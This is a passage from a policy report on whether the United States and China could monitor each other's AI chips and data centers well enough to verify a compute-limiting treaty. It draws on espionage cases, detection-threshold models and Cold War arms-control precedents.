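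South Korea and Taiwan have had similar cases. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT, and alleged that one of them had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand. Taiwanese investigators said in March 2025 that they were investigating 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegally hiring engineers. They accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to hide its role. These are allegations, and some such cases fail. In 2024 an American judge acquitted the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron.

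China's intelligence services also recruit people directly. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a Chinese university, then pressed for technical details. Belgium extradited him to the United States in 2018, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. He returned to China in a prisoner swap in November 2024. Xu was after jet engine technology, but the approach would work just as well on someone who designs cooling for data centers.

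Chinese intelligence services also have more people to approach than American ones do. In the 2023–24 academic year, about 277,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States, while fewer than 1,000 Americans were studying in China. Nearly all of these students have nothing to do with spying. But many engineers at American AI companies have relatives in China whom the authorities there can pressure, while Huawei's isolated chip teams include very few people whom an American officer could meet socially. An engineer in California can also travel, keep a phone and talk to reporters.

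China is therefore probably better placed to learn about American chips and data centers from human sources than the United States is to learn about China's. The CIA's loss of sources in China from 2010 to 2012 is well documented but old, and the agency would keep any good source it has recruited since then secret.

### Open information

The largest difference between the two countries is openness. American data center developers need air permits for turbines and generators, file requests with utilities and regulators, and often face local opponents who publish what they find. The Memphis case alone produced a utility map, a permit limit and aerial photographs, all of which a Chinese analyst could have collected legally from Beijing. American cloud companies also file audited figures for their spending, while ByteDance, the largest tenant of Chinese data centers, is privately held and does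 not.

American developers often register local companies under unfamiliar names and ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements, so a town may not know for months whose data center it is approving. Many of the chips that Epoch AI can't match to a particular site are probably in the United States. The usual permits and filings also don't state the purpose of classified government clusters. Even so, a private data center of 100 megawatts could stay hidden only if contractors, neighbors, a utility and the local press all kept quiet.

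Outsiders know much less about China. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differed by a factor of 15, probably in part because they counted different things, such as old telephone-company server rooms. SemiAnalysis then mapped more than 1,000 facilities belonging to over 60 operators, building by building, and arrived at more than 24 gigawatts. That excludes about 20 gigawatts with a planned opening date and another 30 that companies have only announced. SemiAnalysis's figure for the United States is 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

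Everlyn and colleagues describe mostly ordinary obstacles. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese, ByteDance rents nearly all its space, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. GDS and VNET, two large landlords that are listed, won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba between 2024 and 2026, so an analyst who relied on their accounts would have missed most of the market. A patient private company got past these obstacles, which suggests that much of the earlier ignorance came from lack of effort. An intelligence agency with Chinese speakers and its own satellites should be able to do at least as well.

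But the map is a commercial product, and SemiAnalysis hasn't published an error rate that outsiders could check. It includes only facilities that appear in some record, so it can't show how many don't. It also covers data centers of all kinds, only some of which hold AI chips.

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), an earlier report by the intelligence company Strider and the American nonprofit SCSP, counted only AI sites. It found 207 facilities announced before March 2025 that Chinese sources describe as "intelligence computing centers" or supercomputing centers, of which 106 were operating. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute had already counted more than 250, built or under construction, by mid-2024. The definitions may differ, but Strider's count was at least 40 lower even though it was made months later and included sites that had only been announced.

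Chinese official figures can mislead in the other direction. Strider and SCSP added up more than 750 exaflops of computing power (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second), operating or announced, at 184 of the sites. That is about seven times the national target for 2025 and, if those are 16-bit operations, equals about 760,000 H100s. Local governments have good reason to announce large projects, and the announced sites may not have their chips. In July 2025 Bloomberg found plans in investment approvals, tenders and company filings to install more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips in dozens of data centers in western China. Its reporters couldn't confirm that the operators had obtained them. American officials at the time thought that there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China.

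Unused space in data centers makes all this harder to interpret. Everlyn and colleagues report that many Chinese data centers are partly empty after years of overbuilding, even though AI capacity is scarce. A state that wanted to hide a cluster could install chips in one of these buildings. The buildings already have power lines and cooling equipment, though older halls would need much more of both for AI servers. A monitor looking only for new construction would miss the cluster, but thermal images might show that a cold roof had become warm.

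Some Chinese sources are also disappearing. In 2023 several Chinese databases of companies and academic papers restricted access from abroad, and a revised counterespionage law widened the range of documents the authorities can treat as sensitive. Police also questioned staff at foreign research and consulting firms that year. Foreign reporters can still visit some data center sites. In November 2026 CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* included interviews with farmers in Inner Mongolia and pictures of construction at Ulanqab. But reporters can't commission a low flight over a building they suspect, as xAI's opponents did in Memphis.

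Public sources alone would give Beijing a fairly good list of large American data centers, with their sizes and often their owners. Washington can build a rough list of Chinese ones, but with much more effort and more doubt about who uses them and how full they are.

### Chips and data centers in third countries

The advantage reverses outside the two countries' borders. Huawei's chips now come mostly from Chinese factories, so Washington has to look inside China to count them. American companies design their AI chips at home but have most of them made in Taiwan, with South Korean memory, so Beijing has to look in Taiwan and South Korea.

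| Step | Leading Nvidia chips | Huawei Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, some in Arizona | SMIC in China, plus dies obtained earlier from TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly SK Hynix and Samsung | Stockpiled Korean memory, increasingly Chinese memory |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly Taiwan | China |
| Data centers | Mostly the United States, with growing sites elsewhere | Mostly China |

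Taiwan is an easy place for China to watch. It lies in the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast on which the Chinese military concentrates, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*. TSMC also publishes its sales every month and its revenue by process generation every quarter, which is a better starting point for outsiders than anything SMIC releases, though yield and product mix are again missing. Chinese hackers appear to be looking for such details. The security firm Proofpoint reported in July 2025 that groups aligned with China had targeted Taiwanese chip companies that spring, along with investment analysts who follow the industry. Proofpoint attributed the attacks to espionage but didn't establish what the hackers obtained.

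The US government can require American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google to hand over records of how many chips they order. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also cooperate with it on export controls. This access did not stop TSMC from making Ascend dies despite those controls, but Washington could at least investigate afterward with TSMC's help. Beijing could not count on the same help in checking Nvidia's output.

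China has a smaller window into American data center construction. According to Perrigo, Gladstone AI found that many critical data center components, including generators and transformers, come mostly or only from Chinese factories. The manufacturers know what they shipped, when, and to which buyer. The Harris brothers worried that Beijing might delay deliveries, but a monitor could also use the manufacturers' order records to estimate how much electrical capacity American developers were about to install. It is unknown whether Beijing collects the records for this purpose.

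Both countries also use data centers abroad. Strider and SCSP found two Chinese-owned AI centers outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines. Everlyn and colleagues expect the capacity that large Chinese internet companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. If a quarter of the current capacity held Nvidia chips at the density of Colossus 2, that would be about 590,000 H100-equivalents, or two thirds of all the Ascends that Huawei had sold by March 2026. The quarter is an assumption, since SemiAnalysis doesn't publish how much of the leased space is for AI.

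Washington can examine these sites more easily than anything in Inner Mongolia, because they are in countries with which it has close commercial ties and run largely on chips from American companies. The leased total also excludes the hundreds of thousands of processors that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. Those providers have the contracts, the bills and records of when the chips were running. Beijing can order ByteDance or Alibaba to disclose what they rent, so it knows China's total better than Washington does.

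American companies are building abroad too, including a very large campus in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. China can photograph that campus as easily as one in Texas, and contractors and suppliers from many countries work in the Gulf. But the local government publishes less than an American county does, so Beijing would find a data center there harder to check than the same building in Texas.

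## Would unequal sight make a compute agreement lopsided?

China can learn a lot about American data centers from public records, while the United States gets more help from the countries that make AI chips. If each government relied on its own means to check a compute agreement, they could not monitor each other equally well. The agreement would be lopsided if one could cheat significantly without much risk of being caught and the other could not. This depends on what each can see and on how large a violation must be to matter, which varies with the kind of limit they choose.

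### The case that Washington would see too little

China makes a growing share of its AI chips, and chips made and used in China don't leave the trail abroad that smuggled Nvidia chips do. As Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's, American analysts will lose some of their best evidence, and an agreement would have to last through that change.

The Cold War is a precedent for unequal sight. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* (1985) describes Soviet open sources as containing almost no military information. The United States published more budget documents, congressional hearings and trade journals than any researcher could read. Soviet intelligence agencies learned much more about American forces from this material than American analysts could learn about Soviet forces from Soviet publications.

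SIPRI thought a difference in how the two governments made decisions mattered much more. In Moscow only a few people near the top needed reassurance, and they could agree in private to accept a risk. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. During the debate over SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I, senators including Henry Jackson and John Glenn feared that crucial provisions would be impossible to verify because the United States had lost its listening posts in Iran and the Soviet Union was encrypting data from its missile tests. The Senate never ratified the treaty.

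A compute treaty would face the same test. China's leaders would have to convince only themselves, but an American president would have to convince the Senate, partly with evidence too secret to publish. Even if American agencies saw China's data centers as well as Chinese agencies saw America's, the agreement could fail in Washington for lack of proof. If Congress instead approved it by simple majorities, as it did the Interim Agreement of 1972, the president would need fewer Senate votes but would face the same critics.

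But the Soviet Union was at least as closed as China is today, and the United States still signed SALT I with it because satellites could see missile silos. Large data centers are also easy to see, so China's secrecy matters most for small sites, chip production and how chips are used.

### The case that Beijing would see too little

American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies do, in more places and under more kinds of contract. Chinese analysts can photograph Colossus 2 and read SpaceX's filing about it, but they couldn't learn from either what the computers are working on. If an agreement limited training runs, American permits and filings would not show whether companies were complying.

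*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can use unilateral means to learn the "broad shape" of another state's investment in computing and power. It expects these means to be of limited use in checking rules about computations, because no state has reliable, detailed knowledge of what another's computers do. That limit applies to both the United States and China, but China would have many more chips to monitor.

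American chips abroad make the task harder. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 processors rented in Thailand. If so, the evidence probably came partly from records that American companies or their customers keep. There is no public example of Beijing tracing an American model to particular chips in a third country.

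Some agreements would depend almost entirely on what China could see. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario, set in early 2026, in which an American company working with the US government builds an AI that can do nearly all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war unless development slows. The two governments then sign an agreement under which most of the monitoring applies to the United States. The date has passed without such a crisis, but a Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind would still care more about how well it could monitor sites in Texas than about how well the United States could monitor sites in Inner Mongolia.

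Soviet negotiators in the SALT II talks had a similar worry about cruise missiles, according to SIPRI, because the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and satellites can't distinguish the two. They reportedly offered to limit the encryption of test data if the United States would accept a total ban on cruise missiles. The Soviet Union, though a closed country, also wanted verification when it couldn't identify a weapon from above, and China would be in the same position with American AI chips.

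MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China each run its own verification effort, built on its existing intelligence agencies. But public studies mostly assess detection from one side, so evidence about what China could detect is thin. The AI Futures Project's interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent, for example, is for chips that China might hide from the United States. IFP addresses its monitoring advice to American agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten ask what a monitor could find in general, and state that they did not model mutual verification, such as how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. The claim that China would see enough of the United States therefore rests mostly on inference from American openness.

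### What a tenfold lead does to the numbers

IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, though the ratio is rough because IFP cites only forthcoming work for it. Koopmanschap and Barten's count of leading AI chips also shows China far behind. Of the 20.2 million chips counted, about 1.12 million belong to China, or one for every 17 elsewhere, and some of the chips with unknown owners may also belong to China.

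Suppose China has 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States has 20 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled chips, which would imply a total of about 2 million if they are a third of the country's stock.

| Hidden computing power | If the United States hides it | If China hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the country's own stock | 200,000, equal to 10% of China's stock | 20,000, equal to 0.1% of the US stock |
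| A cluster of 100,000 | 0.5% of its own stock, 5% of China's | 5% of its own stock, 0.5% of the US stock |

Chinese officials would worry about the top row, because an American accounting error of 1 percent would equal a tenth of China's total computing power, even if it were an honest mistake about chips in transit or in storage. American officials would worry about the bottom row. If satellites can miss a cluster of 100,000 chips, China could put 5 percent of its computing power into a single unmonitored site.

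The same ratio also determines how accurately each side must count. To keep the uncertainty below 200,000 H100-equivalents, American analysts would need to know China's stock to within 10 percent, while Chinese analysts would need to know the American stock to within 1 percent. A 20 percent error in the American count would be 4 million, twice China's whole stock. China can start from much better public data, but its estimates would have to be ten times more accurate in percentage terms to have the same absolute uncertainty as the American ones.

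An American cheater would also need less electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to IT power, and about 208 megawatts at Horinger's. That advantage disappears if China saves its smuggled Nvidia chips for a secret site, as a careful planner would.

The lead may also grow. IFP estimates that the American advantage in producing computing power is 50 to 100 times. The advantage in access to computing power is smaller, which IFP attributes to legal sales of chips such as the H200, smuggling, foreign foundries that may make chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese firms' use of American chips through cloud services. IFP wants Washington to close these channels and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and says this could raise the lead to well over a hundredfold. At a hundred to one, a hidden 1 percent of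 the American stock would equal everything China has. IFP argues that a larger lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations. A larger lead would also make it much harder for Beijing to accept an agreement that China had to check with its own satellites and spies.

### Equal caps, proportional cuts and training limits

Whether a given amount of hidden computing power matters depends on the rule it breaks. In the next table, the starting stocks are unchanged and one country hides 200,000 H100-equivalents.

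| Rule | If the United States hides 200,000 | If China hides 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country may keep 2 million | 10% over the cap, using 1% of its original stock | 10% over the cap, using 10% of its original stock |
| Each country cuts its stock by half | American lead rises from 10 to 10.2 times | American lead falls from 10 to 8.3 times |
| No training run above 10^27 operations | Could break the limit in about 175 days | Could break the limit in about 175 days |

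Equal caps would put the heavier burden on Chinese monitors. The United States would have to give up 18 million H100-equivalents, and China would have to verify that they were gone, including those in other countries. Keeping even a tiny fraction of them would be a serious violation. American monitors would have an easier job, because China would start at its cap and could exceed it only by concealing existing chips or by making or importing more. But Washington would be giving up a tenfold lead, so it might refuse equal caps no matter how well it could verify them.

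Proportional cuts would shift the burden to American monitors. If both countries secretly kept an extra 1 percent of their original stocks, the ratio between them would stay at ten to one. But a hidden cluster of fixed size could shrink the American lead noticeably if it were Chinese, while it would hardly change the lead if it were American. A Chinese reserve of 1 million H100-equivalents would cut the lead from ten to one to five to one. The United States would have to find that reserve in the more secretive country, so China's closed society matters most for this kind of agreement. Beijing would have its own reason to object, since the rule would lock in its inferiority.

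A limit on training runs applies to the absolute size of a run, whoever carries it out. A run of 10^27 operations in 100 days would take 350,000 H100s, which is 17.5 percent of China's assumed stock but less than 2 percent of the American one. A Chinese operator would have to divert that share from other work, while an American company could use a small part of its declared data centers, so this limit would put China at a disadvantage. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 3,500 chips, and neither government could expect to notice that many in the other's country by satellite. With a limit that low, the two sides would be almost equally unable to detect violations, so the agreement would be weak rather than lopsided.

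### How much detection is enough?

The arms control standard of adequate verification doesn't require equal sight. It requires that a party be able to detect a violation large enough to matter in time to respond. If both governments can do that, it makes little difference that one could also detect much smaller violations. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz's 1988 testimony about a missile treaty: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

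The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a formal version of this idea. In their model one state might secretly arm and another tries to catch it using only its own intelligence. Leaving out the discount that both states apply to future gains, an agreement can hold if:

(λ + (1 − λ) × τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and S is the benefit from the agreement that the cheater would lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than after punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. The bracket on the left is the chance that others discover the cheating, because the model assumes that everyone learns about a weapon once it exists.

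With invented numbers of a 20 percent chance of success, a cost of 1, a gain of 20 and a lost benefit of 5, the right side is 3, and the agreement holds if the monitor detects at least 50 percent of attempts. If the gain rises to 25, the monitor has to detect 75 percent. Both thresholds assume that success becomes public, which fits missiles better than AI because a state could train a model and keep it secret. If only monitoring could reveal a successful effort, the threshold in the first example would rise from 50 to 60 percent.

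By the same formula, unequal sight makes an agreement lopsided only when one side can catch enough cheating to deter it and the other cannot. Suppose American agencies would catch 70 percent of Chinese attempts and Chinese agencies 55 percent of American ones. If both need to catch 50 percent, the gap is harmless. If both need 60 percent, the agreement restrains only China. If both need 80 percent, it restrains neither, and they have no reason to sign. The rate each side needs may also differ, because cheating may be worth more to one side.

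Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that unilateral monitoring can be enough for some weapons. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Spies couldn't detect small excesses in tonnage, but the British Admiralty judged that any large excess would be easy to see. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because a civilian aircraft factory could switch quickly to bombers. Outsiders can likewise watch a data center being built, but once it is running, it can switch quickly from civilian to military work.

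Coe and Vaynman also argue that a cap needs less monitoring than a ban. A few hidden nuclear weapons matter much less if a country is allowed 100 than if it is allowed none. A cap of 2 million H100-equivalents would likewise tolerate more uncertainty than MIRI's proposal to register every cluster above 16 H100s.

The main danger of the adequacy standard is that governments may misjudge which violations matter. In 1976 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency acknowledged that the ban on biological weapons was hard to verify, especially in closed societies. According to SIPRI, the agency still judged the ban to be in the American interest because such weapons were of doubtful military use. The Soviet Union violated the ban with a huge secret weapons program, as Russia acknowledged in 1992. Officials could make the same kind of mistake with AI if they dismissed a cluster as too small to matter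 and better training methods then made it capable of something important.

Equal sight may also matter for status. SIPRI reported that many countries without advanced satellites found it highly unsatisfactory to rely on national technical means and preferred an international approach. China now has such satellites, but most other countries where American and Chinese companies rent computing power do not.

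### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the two countries signed with Britain that August did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

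According to SIPRI, the United States first wanted the right to inspect every unidentified event, then a fraction of them, then 20 a year. Under John F. Kennedy the demand fell to between 10 and 20, then to eight, and finally to seven, with a fallback of six that Washington never revealed. The Soviet position moved from no inspections to three. The Americans insisted throughout that the number was a technical question, while the Soviets insisted that it was political.

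The Soviets had a point. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs left 20 suspicious events a year unexplained and one of them was a bomb. Three inspections of randomly chosen events would have a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. A seismologist can't determine which chance is enough to deter a government that fears exposure. A growing number of American experts thought three inspections would be enough. The disagreement also went beyond the number of inspections, because the two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work.

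Daley concludes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the nuclear test-ban talks that technical evidence sets the range of plausible risks, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Some politicians also use real uncertainty to block an agreement they dislike for other reasons. For example, a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated the mere possibility as reason enough to reject one, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the work secret.

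*The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test-ban negotiations, goes further, concluding that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and falsely called them a fatal flaw. It argues that adequate verification was feasible and that the main obstacle to further limits was several US administrations' unwillingness to address the real question.

Distributed training could play the same role in a debate over a compute agreement as the underground cavity did in the test-ban debate. A senator who opposed the agreement could point out that small sites are hard to find without mentioning that splitting a run among them adds cost and chances of discovery. Daley expects disputes over what size of secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how fast. Daley also warns that some demands for better verification will be attempts to kill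 the agreement.

The need to decide what counts as adequate monitoring affects the United States and China unequally, even if they can monitor each other equally well. The American standard would emerge from a public fight in which opponents could keep raising it, while Chinese leaders could set theirs in private and lower it if they wanted the agreement enough.

### What a country gives away when it lets others look

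If unilateral monitoring falls short of the threshold, inspections could fill the gap. Coe and Vaynman argue that most arms control fails at this step, because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also learn things that would help their government in a war. An agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to satisfy the inspecting side without endangering the inspected one. If no level of access does both, the two states won't make a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

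In the 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that British promises of protection were worth little. A Chinese government that was far behind in chips might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out. Governments can refuse inspections even when they aren't cheating. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security offices because he feared that the information would help the United States overthrow him. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996.

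Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for closed states, where the government controls the press and the military owns the relevant sites, than for open states with civilian owners. This would make a compute agreement harder to reach if China's secrecy left American agencies below their threshold, because Washington would then ask for inspections in the country with more to lose by granting them.

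American companies would not welcome inspectors either. An inspector would want to check the same machines that hold a data center's most valuable secrets, including its AI models. During the Cold War, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for its treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept its own proposal. The two sides reached an agreement only after they designed narrower inspections. At one missile plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether an outgoing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

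An agreement that relied only on unilateral monitoring would avoid most of this problem, since neither side would admit inspectors. Daley points out that the problem can still return, because fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents then use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires more access. Better AI analysis could speed up this cycle, because software that detects a forbidden run could also be used to infer a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking data.

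Daley adds that a country may not want mutual monitoring if it expects its lead in AI to become permanent, since early warning would help its rival respond. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, such a lead would make G very large, which would raise the required chance of detection. IFP puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months. If American leaders believed this was enough for a lasting monopoly, an equal ability to monitor each other would not persuade them to sign.

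### From counting fans to choosing targets

The information a monitor collects could also help a government attack the sites it finds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival powers will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state lasting dominance or to escape human control. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Their ladder of escalation starts with espionage against the rival's project, then moves to covert interference in training, open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centers and, finally, wider conflict.

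Analysts estimate a site's computing power from its cooling equipment and power supplies, so the same information could be used both to verify an agreement and to plan an attack. SIPRI gives an earlier example from 1955, when Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The proposal could have reduced fear of a surprise attack, but it would also have given the United States the accurate target data it lacked for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces. The Soviet Union, the weaker party, rejected it mainly for that reason.

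Baker and colleagues think the danger from declaring data centers is limited. They note that the two superpowers later shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk. Hendrycks and colleagues see a benefit in transparency, because a government that could tell ordinary AI services from a dangerous project would have less reason to attack the services. That argument works only if the monitor can see how a rival uses its chips, which is the hardest thing to learn without consent. A government that saw only a large building with a lot of cooling equipment might threaten the wrong site.

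The locations of the largest data centers are already public in both countries, so a list of them would add little to either side's targeting. Washington would learn more from a complete list of medium-sized sites than Beijing would, so China would have more to fear from sharing one. But the largest known American site may be the more tempting single target, because under the assumed stocks Colossus 2 holds about 7 percent of American computing power, while Horinger holds about 4 percent of China's.

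## Which treaty rules could make unilateral monitoring work better?

A treaty can make its parties easier to monitor even if it doesn't allow inspectors. The Cold War agreements did this by limiting what each side could do to the other's satellites and to the objects those satellites photographed. SALT II, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, had the most detailed rules of this kind. Although the US Senate never ratified it, both governments broadly observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections, according to Morić and Korda's *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025). Three of its rules have plausible counterparts in a compute agreement.

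| Rule in SALT II | Data centers | Fabs |
|---|---|---|
| No interference with the other side's national technical means | No lasers or jamming against satellites passing over | The same |
| No deliberate concealment that impedes verification | Cooling units and transformers stay outdoors and uncovered | Gas plants stay in view; no covered links between declared and undeclared plants |
| No encryption of missile test data where it impedes verification | Share electricity readings from declared sites | Share monthly wafer counts for lines that can make AI chips |

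### Interference, concealment and encryption

Under the ban on interference, a government didn't have to prove what the other side was hiding, because blinding a satellite over a missile field was itself a violation. A compute agreement could copy this rule almost word for word.

Deciding which means of monitoring to protect is hard. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, counts cyber and signals collection as national technical means and forbids interference with them. Under a literal reading, China would break the rule by helping Huawei fix the vulnerability the NSA used to enter its network, and the United States would break it by helping an AI company shut out Chinese hackers. The draft protects only monitoring that is consistent with international law, but governments disagree about whether spying through computer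 networks is lawful. A rule limited to satellites and other remote sensors would avoid this problem, but it would help Washington slightly more than Beijing, which relies less on satellites.

The ban on concealment covered only deliberate measures, and neither side had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". In the 1970s the United States put shelters over Minuteman missile silos while crews worked on them. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its view, and the United States said they kept out the weather. SALT II then banned any shelter over a silo that impeded verification.

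A ban on concealment would do little for data centers if it exempted current practices. Chinese operators already put substations inside plain buildings, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside. Negotiators would have to list the equipment that must stay visible. American companies would bear some of the cost, but the United States would probably gain more, since it has fewer other ways to learn about Chinese sites than China has to learn about American ones.

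SALT II also required a party to give a converted plane "functionally related observable differences" before removing it from the count of heavy bombers. These were visible features that showed whether the plane could still do a bomber's job. A similar rule for data centers would exempt a building from the limits only if it lacked the outdoor cooling and power supply that AI servers need. The North zone at Horinger already looks like this, which is why outside analysts left it out of their estimate. An owner who wanted to convert such a building would have to add the equipment in view of satellites.

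SALT II's encryption rule protected access to information that photographs couldn't supply. Missiles on test flights radio measurements to the ground, and each side intercepted the other's signals to work out things like a missile's weight. The treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but it didn't list the measurements that verification required. From 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking the rule, but Washington couldn't say exactly which signals it needed without revealing what it could intercept. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both nuclear arsenals, avoided this problem by requiring each side to hand over almost all the data from its test flights, along with any equipment needed to play the recordings.

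The closest thing a data center has to a broadcast of its workload is its second-to-second electricity use, which may help distinguish training from answering customers. A ban on disguising the load would run into the SALT II problem, because operators also have good reasons to smooth out power swings with batteries. An agreement modeled on START I would instead require each party to share raw meter readings from declared sites. Satellites could catch some false readings, since a hall that really had no load should have cold equipment on its roof. Both governments would learn something they can't learn now, though Beijing would probably gain more because the United States has far more chips.

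### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help direct a nationwide missile defense. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a large new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. Analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years. Its two buildings were about ten stories tall and almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

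The United States raised the matter that year in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US–Soviet body for questions about compliance. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. In an internal note in December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the antenna faced into the country to cover missiles arriving from the northeast, and that this contradicted the treaty. The Soviet government kept defending the station in public.

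In 1987 the Soviets let American visitors tour the Krasnoyarsk radar station. They also accused the United States of planning an illegal radar at Fylingdales in Britain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*. In July 1988 they offered to dismantle the station if Washington promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Washington refused to bargain over a violation, and Moscow transferred the radar to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* called the dispute "very much a matter of 'face'". In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an "open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

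Satellite pictures showed the location and direction of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk but could not prove its purpose, and the ABM Treaty's exception for space tracking gave Moscow an excuse for six years. A compute agreement would invite the same argument if it exempted data centers used for weather forecasting or ordinary cloud services. A better rule would require each party to declare every building with more than a set amount of cooling, whatever its purpose. A monitor could then detect a violation by comparing satellite pictures with the list of declared buildings.

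In this case, satellites also took several years to detect a ten-story building, far longer than Chinese companies need to finish a large data center. Satellites photograph the ground far more often today, but a data center looks much more like the buildings around it than a giant radar does.

### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of North Koreans digging into a mountainside 25 miles northeast of Yongbyon, the country's nuclear research center. Unnamed officials said intelligence analysts believed the North meant to build a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant there. The Pentagon denied that the story was accurate, but the press kept repeating it, according to the Nautilus Institute.

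The suspicion had reasonable grounds. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, workers had dug out enough soil to make room for a reactor, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of its cooling system. The military crew that built Yongbyon was working there. But Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, argued in *North Korea’s Underground Construction* that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy. He had seen on his visits that the country used underground sites for many purposes, and he urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

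North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. It settled for food aid, although Washington maintained that the aid was purely humanitarian. In May 1999, nine months after the first report, 14 Americans spent three days at the site. They found a large, empty tunnel complex that was still almost all bare rock. The US government concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and not well designed for extracting plutonium, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second team visited a year later and found no changes.

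The satellites had correctly shown the digging, but analysts drew the wrong conclusion from it. Even the visit couldn't establish what North Korea had intended. The State Department noted that construction had not reached the stage when any relevant equipment would be present, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999).

A nine-month delay would hamper the investigation of a hidden data center more than it did the investigation of the tunnels. A working reactor would have left radioactive traces, so bare rock was good evidence that nobody had run one there. The owner of a data center could truck the servers out in a few weeks and plausibly explain the empty rooms as overbuilding. To catch the servers in place, a monitor would need quick access or a source who works there.

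### Evidence that a government can't show

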